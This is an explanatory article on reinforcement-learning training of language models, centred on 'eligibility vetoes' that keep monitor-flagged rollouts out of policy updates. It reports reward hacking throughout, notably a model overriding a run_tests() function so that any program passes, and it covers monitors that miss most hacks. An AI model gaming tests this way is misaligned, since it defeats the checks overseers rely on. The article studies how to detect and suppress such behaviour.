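# Eligibility vetoes in reinforcement learning: leaving rollouts out of the policy update on grounds other than reward

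## How sampled attempts change a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers use it on language models that can already write, to make them better at mathematics, programming and conversation. Normally the algorithm uses every graded attempt. An eligibility veto is a second judgement, separate from the grade, that can exclude an attempt from the adjustment.

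### Policy, prompt, rollout, reward

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. One puzzle is to find the median of two sorted lists of numbers. The puzzle's text, including its formatting instructions, is the *prompt*. Each complete answer the model writes is a *rollout*, which some papers call a trajectory. In longer tasks, where a model runs commands and reads the output, the rollout includes the whole sequence.

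A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole rollout. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over everything it might write, and training changes that distribution.

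The *reward* is a number that says how well a rollout did. Wong and colleagues gave a program 3.0 for passing all the unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) and 0.5 for compiling. A working program therefore received 3.5, one that compiled but failed a test received 0.5, and one that did not compile received 0. Each training step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 256 programs, and a run on this task lasted 400 steps.

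### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average reward, which is calculated by multiplying the reward for each text the model could write by that text's probability, then adding up the results. Slightly changing the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) changes the probabilities but not the reward for any given text, so we only need to work out how each probability changes. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to move the parameters to increase that quantity fastest.

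Nobody can sum over every possible text. The way round this, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, is a small piece of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. After that substitution the sum is once more an average over texts that the model itself writes, and a modest number of rollouts gives an estimate of it. The result is the policy gradient:

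$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a rollout, θ the parameters, *J* the average reward, π(*y* | *x*) the probability that the policy writes *y* in answer to *x*, and 𝔼 an average over sampled rollouts. The first factor, *A*, is the *advantage*, a number that weights the rollout. The second factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the rollout more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. If the advantage is zero, the rollout contributes nothing.

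The log-probability of a rollout is a sum over its tokens, so the simplest algorithms apply one weight to all of them, whether or not each was a good choice. Text from outside the model, such as a tool's error message, adds no term to the update because its probability does not depend on the model's parameters.

### Why there is a baseline

The simplest weight is the reward itself, which gives the right direction on average but is very noisy. In the median puzzle, a program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5, so with raw rewards the update would still push the model *towards* that program, though less strongly than towards one that works. The model comes to favour the good programs only over many samples.

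The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a reference reward such as an average, from each reward to get the advantage. With a baseline of 1.1, the working program has a weight of +2.4 and the broken one −0.6, so the update now makes the broken program less likely.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the goal of training. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one whatever the parameters are, so subtracting the same amount from every text's reward has no effect on the update on average. Lambert states that the baseline may depend on the prompt, but not on the rollout whose reward it adjusts. Under that condition, the expected update stays the same and only the noise shrinks. Within a particular batch, though, the subtraction matters a good deal because it determines which rollouts the update makes less likely.

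### GRPO

An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model, which learns to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout *i* in its *group* is

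$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* is a reward, *G* the number of rollouts in the group, and std the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" for improving language models' reasoning, and most of the experiments that matter here use it or a close relative.

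Groups of four are enough to show how it behaves. The rewards below follow the scheme of Wong and colleagues.

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program works | 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.125 | +1.71, −0.45, −0.45, −0.81 |
| Three programs work | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 2.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| None works, one fails to compile | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
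| None works, all compile | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second and third rows have identical advantages. Three broken programs are reinforced as strongly as three working ones, because each set beat its own group's average and dividing by the standard deviation removed the difference in scale. *CoRPO* (2025) makes this its main criticism of GRPO: the signal depends on whether a rollout outperforms its group, not on whether it is correct. Because advantages are computed relative to the group, each rollout affects the model in two ways. Its own advantage weights its contribution to the update, and its reward shifts the mean and standard deviation used to compute the other rollouts' advantages.

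In the last row the spread is zero, so the advantages can't be calculated by dividing by it. The standard convention, as *ExTra* (2026) gives it, is to set them all to zero, so the group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens however many of the rollouts were wrong.

Lambert notes that some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Without it, though, a hard problem that one rollout in sixteen solves loses that extra weight, and such a problem may be especially worth learning from.

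Training code often takes several small steps on the same batch of rollouts. To keep these steps from changing the model too much, GRPO uses PPO's *clip*, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction.

### The KL term

GRPO in its original form also includes a penalty, independent of the reward, for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. To compute the divergence, one samples text from the current model, subtracts the text's log-probability under the reference model from that under the current model, and averages the result. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the current model often produces text that the reference model would hardly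 ever produce.

A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, because a model can raise its reward by producing strange output. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers among the symptoms of training that has gone too far. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Many current implementations set β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, but Wong and colleagues kept the penalty.

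### Fine-tuning on accepted samples

A simpler way to learn from graded rollouts is to sample several answers to each prompt, keep only the best (in practice, the correct ones), and train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by the model instead of by people. It is called rejection sampling or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). In policy gradient terms, accepted rollouts have a weight of one and rejected rollouts a weight of zero, so no rollout has a negative weight.

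In the first row of the table, RAFT would train only on the working program, making it more likely. The other three would lose a little probability only because the total must stay at one. GRPO would also train on those three, directly making them less likely.

The evidence on how much negative weights help is mixed. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO beat an online form of rejection sampling on two mathematics benchmarks, and attributes this partly to penalising wrong answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) then ran a more careful comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, using four rollouts per prompt. They gave RAFT the same correction for reused samples and the same clipping as GRPO, and called the result RAFT++. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ averaged 56.1% across three benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%. On a smaller Llama model, the scores were 27.6% and 28.4%.

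RAFT++ led GRPO for the first 100 to 200 training steps. By then its outputs had become too uniform, which left the model less to discover, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also tested plain Reinforce, which uses rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, and it scored only 24.2% on the Llama model. They attributed much of that weakness to prompts where every rollout was wrong, because Reinforce makes all of those rollouts less likely, whereas GRPO gives them zero advantage. In these tests, negative weights added little to scores, and careless ones lowered them. But these are mathematics benchmarks, where a wrong answer is useless rather than harmful, and they do not measure how well a negative weight suppresses a specific behaviour that the developer wants to remove.

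### When the reward is wrong

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. Wong and colleagues deliberately built such a flaw into their coding task. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, and if the model's answer contains its own function of that name, the model's version replaces the real one. A run_tests() that checks nothing passes any program, so the answer earns the full 3.5. Before training, the model solved about 20% of these puzzles, so an honest attempt was worth roughly 1.1 on average at best. Although nobody told the model to cheat, hacks came to outnumber correct answers on the standard set of puzzles in every run without a safeguard. If a hack replaced the working program in the first row of the table, its advantage would be the same +1.71.

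Training can also reward flawed reasoning by accident. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,000 samples from a mathematics model and found that 26.28% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, as judged by the language model Claude. A reward based only on the final answer gives those samples full credit.

### Monitors and their errors

Catching such cases requires a second source of information, called a *monitor*. A monitor can be a fixed rule, a program, a language model acting as judge, or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). Judges and probes usually produce a score, and the monitor flags the rollout if the score exceeds a threshold the developer sets.

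Two numbers describe how good the flags are. *Recall* is the share of truly bad rollouts that the monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable rollouts that it flags by mistake. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 rollouts are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rollouts | 136 | 64 | 200 |
| Acceptable rollouts | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is 136 out of 200, or 68%, and the false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both. How far a flag can be trusted also depends on how common bad rollouts are. If only 20 of the 1,000 rollouts were bad, the same monitor would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 49 acceptable ones, so most of its flags would be mistakes. This is likely early in training, when hacks are still rare.

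The percentages in the table are realistic. Wong and colleagues set their standard thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on validation data. One of their probes, for detecting invented facts in short biographies, had a recall of 68% on its training data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning. Out of 200 bad rollouts, it would miss about 140 at the lower recall, compared with 64 at the higher one.

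A flag on a rollout changes the model only if the developer acts on it. One option is a *penalty*, an amount subtracted from the rollout's reward. The reduced reward then goes through the advantage formula like any other. The other option is the eligibility veto, which keeps the rollout from contributing to the update.

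## Separating permission from reward

A penalty merges two facts about a rollout, how well it did and whether something was wrong with it, into one number. An eligibility veto keeps them apart. Each rollout *i* carries a reward *r* and a flag *e*, which is 1 if the rollout may train the model and 0 if it may not. A judgement other than the reward sets the flag, and only rollouts with *e* = 1 enter the policy-gradient sum:

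$$g = \sum_i e_i\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

| | Eligible (*e* = 1) | Vetoed (*e* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward above the baseline | Update makes the rollout more likely | No contribution |
| Reward below the baseline | Update makes the rollout less likely | No contribution |

The formula leaves open whether a vetoed rollout's reward still counts towards its group's mean, which is a separate design choice.

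This definition commits the designer to two claims. One is that a high reward cannot override a veto. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes the same distinction for grading schemes. A response can make up for a deduction by earning more points elsewhere, but it cannot make up for triggering a "failure clause", a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the credit entirely. In that scheme the clause cancels only one part of the grade, whereas a veto applies to the whole rollout.

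The other claim is that the flag carries no information about how bad the rollout was. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) studied agents that make tool calls, which are requests to outside software, for instance to send money. A program counted the forbidden calls in each rollout, but Yu used only whether the count was zero when choosing examples for the model to imitate. One forbidden transfer therefore made a rollout ineligible, just as ten would.

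### What a veto is not

The most similar method to a veto is a penalty. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier project on the same LeetCode loophole that Wong and colleagues studied, tried both on flagged rollouts. Its penalty subtracted an amount equal to the reward for correctness, while its veto, called "screening", removed the rollouts from the gradient update. On the reward scale of Wong and colleagues, such a penalty leaves a hack with 0.5 instead of 3.5. If the other three programs in the group earned 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the penalised hack is still above average, with an advantage of +0.58, whereas a vetoed hack contributes nothing in any group.

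Some papers use the word "veto" for setting a rollout's reward to zero, which still leaves the rollout in the policy update. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) grades open-ended answers by the share of criteria they satisfy. When a judge model detects the policy gaming a criterion, it can add a constraint against that behavior, and a "veto reward" then gives zero to any answer that breaks the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives zero to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. High scores on other criteria can't make up for these failures, so in that respect the answers resemble vetoed rollouts. But if the other three answers in a group of four score 0.8, the zeroed answer gets an advantage of −1.73, and the update makes it less likely.

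The same confusion appears in the comments on *Consent-Based RL*, a forum post proposing that an earlier copy of the model approve each rollout before the rollout trains its successor. One commenter equated this with an extra reward of either 0 or minus infinity. In a policy gradient, however, an enormous negative reward pushes the model hard away from a rollout, while a veto keeps the rollout from affecting the update. The two would be equivalent when picking the single best rollout.

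Rejection sampling, as in RAFT, also gives some rollouts a weight of zero, but it chooses them by reward. In Yu's experiment, one copy of a model trained on 181 of its own successful rollouts, with no veto. Another copy trained on 158 successful rollouts, with a veto on any that contained a forbidden call.

Dropping a prompt because all its rollouts earned the same reward is also not a veto, because nobody has judged those rollouts unfit to learn from. Their advantages are zero, so dropping them removes no reward signal. Such groups are common. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculated that if a model solves a task one time in twenty, a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32.

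Masking applies to individual tokens rather than whole rollouts. The training formula of Pu and colleagues has a set of excluded rollouts and a separate token mask, which removes text that the environment wrote, such as a program's output, from every rollout. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, masks tool output in the same way. A masked rollout still trains the model through the tokens that the model wrote.

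Blocking an action changes the rollout itself, while a veto changes only what the model learns from it. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into a gate that refuses forbidden tool calls before they run, and the agent can then look for another way to do the task. Yu notes that developers typically discard a gate's decisions once it has enforced them, and the model goes on attempting the same calls. *SafeExplorer* (2026) combines blocking with masking. A recovery controller takes over when the agent reaches an unsafe state, and training leaves those steps out of the policy-gradient term but keeps the rest of the rollout.

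A developer can also discard a whole trained model. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Suppose the developer trains a model, tests it, and if it fails, discards it and tries another idea. Of all the models trained this way, 9% are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass, so the model the developer finally keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises test failures during training, the post guesses that the chance stays near 10%, because in this example a small change to a misaligned model is enough for it to pass.

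A veto on rollouts shares features with both procedures. It discards rollouts instead of penalising them, but the same model then keeps sampling and learning under the same monitor, often for hundreds of steps. The 50% calculation doesn't apply here because it assumes independent fresh starts.

### Hard cases

The simplest use of the veto is to exclude a rollout that reaches a correct answer through an unsafe step, where the reward is high but the flag is 0. Such rollouts may be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench, which tests agents serving simulated airline and shop customers under written rules. Between 27% and 78% of the successes reported by the benchmark contained a violation, such as breaking an eligibility rule or inventing a policy. This range indicates how much a reward based on the final result can miss. It does not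 estimate how many training rollouts a veto would remove, because the models had already been trained and GPT-5 did most of the judging.

If an attempt is unsafe and also fails, the definition gives it a flag of 0, and the veto removes a negative weight that would have made the unsafe attempt less likely. On the airline tasks of a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, an ineligible cancellation corrupts the final database, so it already counts as a task failure, as *NOMOS* points out. A veto there would mostly discard rollouts that the reward already discourages. A designer could avoid this by vetoing unsafe rollouts only when they succeed, but then the flag would depend on the reward.

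*EmbodyAgent* (2026), which trains agents to act in a simulator by writing Python, has a flag of that mixed kind. It rejects rollouts that failed *and* accumulated more than a million tokens of context, because they fill the computer's memory and contain little to learn from. It then samples up to three replacements per group. Successful rollouts of the same length stay in, so the flag isn't a pure veto. A pure veto would give the same result if only the reward changed. It can still correlate with reward. For example, a monitor for test tampering will mostly flag high-reward rollouts, but it flags them because of the tampering.

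A veto can also depend on how a rollout ranks within its group. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) aimed to make a reasoning model's answers shorter. In one setting, the model sampled 16 answers per question, and all but the 8 shortest were given zero advantage. The paper's highlighted results show that filtering by length removed 46% to 71% of the growth in length that ordinary GRPO had caused, depending on the benchmark, while maintaining accuracy. Keeping 6 answers out of 8 removed only about 2–12% on three of those benchmarks. The method separates permission from reward, because a long answer can't qualify by being correct. It is still an odd veto, because it excludes half the answers even if all 16 are concise, and the same answer might be kept in one group and excluded in another.

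Shrivastava and colleagues also ranked answers by reward divided by length. That version fails the test, since a long answer can still be kept if its reward is high enough. They call their filtering "implicit" reward shaping, which describes this version well.

When an environment crashes, the reward is unreliable, though the rollout itself may be fine. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that roughly 16% of an audited sample of early rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works. *ClawGym II* (2026) excludes explicit sandbox failures from both the advantage calculation and the update. This exclusion fits the definition of an eligibility veto because the evidence for the flag comes from the server, not the score.

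Whether to exclude a crashed rollout has to depend on what caused the crash, though. Pu and colleagues give a reward of 0 to an agent that writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory, and exclude a rollout only when the server identifies the failure as a server fault. Before they stabilised their server, runs stalled at about 47% of tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer chores. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%. They can't say how much of that gain came from excluding rollouts and how much from having fewer crashes.

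### Why keep the flag separate

Using a penalty means deciding how much task success one violation is worth. Yu writes the combined reward as *u* − λ*v*, where *u* is 1 for success, *v* counts violations and λ is the exchange rate. Yu's training methods depend only on whether *v* is zero, so λ needs no tuning. When a penalty is used, its size matters. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the correctness reward, and the light ones did not stop the hacking. With the heaviest, in a version where the penalty grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model wrote only incorrect programs.

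A veto still involves a trade-off between safety and success. When the veto comes from a monitor, the trade-off depends on the monitor's threshold. Wong and colleagues compared probes with false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and a higher rate misses fewer hacks but loses more good rollouts. A fixed rule has no threshold, but it can still be too strict. Yu's gate found violations in 71 successful training rollouts, and in 26 of them it rejected a change that the user had requested. With a veto, though, the designer doesn't have to choose how many points of reward to deduct for a violation, a number that is harder to justify than a threshold.

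Separating the flag from the reward also lets different people maintain each, which is useful because those who know whether a program works often aren't those who know whether an action is allowed. Yu's rules come from a one-page security policy, and each is labeled with the sentence it enforces, so whoever is responsible for the policy could revise it without changing the task reward. *Consent-Based RL* suggests leaving the decision to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This copy doesn't drift during training, and if copies saved at different stages disagree about a rollout, a human investigates.

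Even with separate ownership, training would still favour output that looks good to the judge, as a commenter on the proposal objected. The post also notes that an old judge may not be able to interpret what a newer model has learned. In its example, a delivery vehicle hits what the old model identifies as a box, while the new model recognises that there is a person inside.

Separating permission from reward also makes the audit record clearer. In the LeetCode task, a logged reward of 0.5 could come from an honest program that failed its tests or a hack that lost 3.0 to a penalty. A flag with a reason attached distinguishes the two. Yu's system identifies a rule for each refusal, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives every rollout a typed reason for ending, so that the training software can distinguish a completed task from an exhausted budget or an execution failure.

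But a developer could get the same benefit by logging the penalty separately, and a veto leaves no record unless someone keeps one. Pu and colleagues did not log how many rollouts they excluded at each step, so they could not report an exclusion rate or test how much the exclusions had affected their results. A missing record matters more with a veto than with a penalty, because the excluded rollouts also leave no trace in the update.

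The last reason is that a veto is neutral when blame is unclear. The forum post *Misalignment classifiers* points out that whether misalignment is intentional depends on more than the rollout itself. One agent may fail a test by mistake and another on purpose, and their transcripts can look alike. A penalty treats each failure as if it were deliberate, whereas a veto lets the developer leave the rollout out of the update when nobody can tell which kind it was.

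*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, another forum post, builds this idea into a training scheme. Instead of just attempting a task, the model may report that it is open to cheating. The model explains the loophole and submits two short, nearly identical answers as evidence. Both deserve to fail, but one passes because it uses the hack. If judge models accept the report after examining this evidence, the model receives more reward than it would for solving the task, perhaps 110% of the full reward.

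If the judges reject a report and the model makes such mistakes only occasionally, the post proposes giving the model no update in either direction. The model then faces the same task again, with a prompt saying that it can't report. The judges inspect the new answer alongside the rejected report, and the model receives a severe penalty if it used, or tried to use, the loophole it described. Withholding the first update protects honest mistakes, because penalizing every rejected report would teach the model to keep quiet about loopholes it wasn't sure of. The post describes the scheme as untested.

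Its weak point is that a false report carries almost no penalty. If the judges detect it, the rollout is left out of the update and the model tries again, but if they are fooled, the rollout enters the update with the highest reward available. The update would therefore include false reports only when they succeeded, which over many steps would favour false reporting. To deter this kind of gambling, the post proposes penalising a model that makes false reports too often, and mixing in tasks that are believed to be secure, where any report is suspect. Only occasional mistakes are then treated neutrally, and someone has to decide how many to allow.

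Crashes raise the same difficulty even when the model isn't gambling. If the model causes a fault that the server records as a server fault, the group loses a real failure and the remaining rollouts overstate the model's performance. Pu and colleagues know of no way to attribute faults exactly when an agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment.

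## How a vetoed rollout is taken out of the update

Implementations remove a vetoed rollout at different points in a training step, and the remaining rollouts get different advantages as a result.

One GRPO step with a veto looks like this, leaving out the clip and the averaging over tokens:

```
for each prompt in the batch:
    y = sample G rollouts from the policy
    r = score(y)                  # rewards
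    e = judge(y)                  # 1 = eligible, 0 = vetoed
        # REFILL: sample again until G rollouts are eligible

    pool = all rollouts in y
        # REMOVE BEFORE NORMALISING: pool = eligible rollouts only
    A = (r - mean(r[pool])) / std(r[pool])

    policy_loss = -sum(e * A * log_prob(y)) / N
        # MASK: e sets every vetoed term to zero
        # N can be the old count (G) or the new one (sum of e)
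    kl_loss = beta * KL(y)
        # with or without the vetoed rollouts
    total_loss += policy_loss + kl_loss

change the parameters a little to reduce total_loss
```

The loss is the negative of the policy-gradient objective, because optimisers minimise. In every version, *e* keeps the vetoed rollout's own policy term at zero, but the versions differ in whether that rollout's reward still affects the other rollouts.

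### A group of eight

Suppose a group contains two honest successes, four honest failures and two hacks, and the monitor flags both hacks. Successes and hacks earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0.

| Treatment | Honest successes (2) | Honest failures (4) | Hacks (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Removal before normalisation | +1.41 | −0.71 | vetoed |
| Masking after normalisation | +1 | −1 | vetoed |
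| Penalty of 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

When rewards are only 0 or 1, *sGPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as √((*G* − *n*)/*n*), where *n* of the *G* rollouts succeed. With no intervention, four of eight rollouts succeed and the advantage is 1. Removing the two hacks leaves two successes in six, which raises the advantage to √2, or 1.41. A penalty of 1 turns the hacks into failures, so two of eight succeed and the advantage is √3, or 1.73. A penalty of 2 gives each hack a reward of −1. The group's mean reward is then 0, the same as the reward for each honest failure, so the honest failures don't contribute to the update.

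Masking the hacks after normalisation leaves the honest attempts with advantages calculated with the hacks included. If two honest attempts have an advantage of +1 and four have −1, the remaining advantages add up to −2, whereas GRPO's advantages normally add up to zero.

*GRPODropout* (2026), which studies deleting rollouts to save computation, shows that in a simplified model of an update, all texts with zero advantage shift in probability by the same proportion, whatever their quality. They become less likely if the average advantage is positive and more likely if it is negative, because the probabilities must add up to one. A masked hack has zero advantage, and the average in this group is negative, so the hack would become slightly more likely even though the veto removed its own term. In a real network, the probabilities of different texts don't change independently, and a hack that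 shares most of its code with an honest failure may become less likely along with it.

*GRPODropout* corrects this by recentring the advantages that remain. Their mean here is −0.33, and subtracting it gives +1.33 for the successes and −0.67 for the failures. Removing the hacks before normalisation gives almost the same result. The scale differs slightly because the standard deviation in *GRPODropout* still includes the hacks.

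The distortion gets worse as the share of hacks rises. If seven of the eight rollouts are hacks and the last is an honest failure, masking after normalisation leaves that failure with an advantage of −2.65. If the last is an honest success, its advantage is zero, because every rollout earned the same reward. Removing the hacks before normalisation gives the honest rollout an advantage of zero in both cases.

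### In or out of the baseline

Wong and colleagues remove flagged rollouts before normalisation. They compute each group's mean and standard deviation from the unflagged programs alone, so those programs are compared only with one another. A flagged program's policy-gradient term is zero.

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) masked unfinished rollouts after normalisation. They trained research agents, models that answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. About 10–15% of the rollouts ran out of tokens or turns before reaching an answer. Each of these gets a reward of −0.2, which counts towards the mean and standard deviation of its group of 16, and a mask then removes all its tokens from the loss. They wanted unfinished attempts to inform the comparison without directly destabilising the update. When they instead trained on these rollouts as ordinary failures,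 scores dropped by 1.3 to 4.2 points across their benchmarks. This result supports masking the rollouts over training on them, but it doesn't show whether masking works better than removing them before normalisation.

Here the masked rollouts have low rewards, so the distortion is in the opposite direction. Suppose a group has two unfinished rollouts, which earn −0.2 each, and 14 finished ones that are correctly formatted but wrong, which earn 0. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.38, so the update reinforces all 14 because the other two rollouts hit the length limit. Removing the unfinished rollouts before normalisation would leave 14 equal rewards and no update.

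In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared removing vetoed rollouts before normalisation with masking them afterwards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which about 40% of responses exceeded early in this stage of training. When they removed these responses before normalisation, accuracy among the finished responses rose, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. When they masked them after normalisation, overall accuracy kept rising, and the run behaved like something between removal and no veto.

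One possible explanation is the effect on the baseline. A response that hit the length limit earned 0. Keeping that 0 in the baseline raised the advantages of finished responses, right or wrong, which indirectly discouraged overrunning. Removing it before computing the baseline left no incentive to finish. He and colleagues suspect that the smaller effective batch also made removal less effective. When they tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, all three treatments scored the same on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and their final recipe uses no veto on truncated responses.

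The choice between removing a vetoed rollout before normalisation and masking it afterwards depends on whether its reward is roughly right. Masking afterwards preserves part of the information in that reward, which is useful when the reward is low because the attempt failed to produce an answer. A hack's reward is high and false, and leaving it in the baseline makes the advantages of honest rollouts too low, so removal before normalisation is the safer default for hacks.

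Some filters can only run after normalisation because they depend on the advantage. *F-TIS* (2026) evaluates one for off-policy rollouts, which are those written by a different model or an older version of the current one. The filter excludes a rollout if its advantage is negative *and* the current model differs greatly from the one that wrote it. This isn't a pure veto, because the decision depends partly on reward. The filter prevented the training collapse that occurred without it.

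### Sampling replacements

The third option is to keep sampling until the group has its full number of eligible rollouts. If the monitor flags a fraction *f* of rollouts, filling a group of *G* takes *G*/(1 − *f*) samples on average. A group of eight takes about 11 samples when the monitor flags a quarter of rollouts, and 80 when it flags nine in ten. A practical implementation therefore needs a cap on the number of samples and a rule for groups that reach it.

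Several training systems oversample in this way, though mostly to find groups that contain both successes and failures. *Neos* (2026), which trains a model to combine web search with reasoning about images, starts up to twice as many rollouts as an update needs and then selects exactly the planned number. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for each one it needs and generates 16 answers to every candidate. It keeps the groups in which rewards differ and gives zero weight to any slot it can't fill. Generating all those answers takes a lot of compute, but the system runs the training pass, which is also compute-intensive, only on the groups it keeps.

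The rule for choosing replacements affects the baseline. If replacements enter the group regardless of their reward, the group is a fair sample of the model's eligible behaviour. *Neos* reserves places for one success and one failure when it has spare rollouts, which can change the success rate within the group. Replacing the whole prompt would tend to remove from training the prompts where the model hacks most often, which may be the ones where it most needs honest examples.

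A developer can also stop a rollout before it is finished. *Selective Rollout* (2026) pauses rollouts after a set number of steps and measures how much those in a group differ. If they are too similar, it abandons the group and leaves it out of both the advantage calculation and the loss. A monitor that could judge partial rollouts could intervene at the same point, saving the compute needed to finish rollouts it would veto anyway.

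### How much of the batch is left

Without replacements, a veto shrinks the batch twice. It takes out the flagged rollouts, and it makes the remaining groups more likely to have equal rewards, in which case they contribute no reward signal either. If each eligible rollout succeeds with probability *p* and *k* of them remain, the chance that all their rewards are equal is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives it for a full group. In a batch like that of Wong and colleagues, with 16 groups of 16, suppose 20% of eligible rollouts succeed and the monitor flags the same number in every group:

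| Eligible rollouts per group | Eligible in the batch | Chance of equal rewards | Rollouts with a reward signal, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 3% | 249 |
| 8 | 128 | 17% | 107 |
| 4 | 64 | 41% | 38 |
| 2 | 32 | 68% | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 0 |

A monitor that flags three-quarters of the rollouts removes about 85% of the usable signal. Real batches would lose somewhat more, because very easy or very hard prompts are more likely to produce equal rewards. Wong and colleagues warn of this loss when their monitor flags many rollouts.

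The last row, where only one rollout remains, needs its own rule in the code. The rollout's reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage is zero divided by zero. Some implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes the advantage zero. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, defines advantages only for groups with more than one valid member. It also checks that groups are complete, so that a missing rollout can't change the comparison unnoticed.

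Excluding rollouts removes comparisons from training, which can lower the final score. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026), a coding agent's attempts are stopped early if a judge finds them unpromising. A model trained with those attempts in its groups solved 27.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 25.8% for a model trained without them. With a different judge, the figures were 26.0% and 23.4%. But these were weak attempts that the training could usefully treat as negative examples. The result is weak evidence about excluding hacks, because their high rewards would make them positive examples.

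### The KL loss on vetoed tokens

A veto on the policy term does not automatically cover the KL term. Wong and colleagues still apply the KL loss to flagged rollouts, to keep the total comparable with runs that have no veto. Their vetoed hacks therefore still pull the model slightly back towards the reference model.

The size of that pull is easy to work out for a common form of the KL loss, which He and colleagues write out. On the first pass over a batch, it acts on each token like an extra advantage of

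$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)$$

where π is the token's probability under the current model and π_ref its probability under the reference model. If training has made a hack's tokens more likely than they were in the reference model, the KL loss pushes them down, but never by more than β. Wong and colleagues set β to 0.001. Next to ordinary advantages of around 1, that is hardly a penalty. Zeng and colleagues use no KL loss, so their masked rollouts have no direct effect of any kind.

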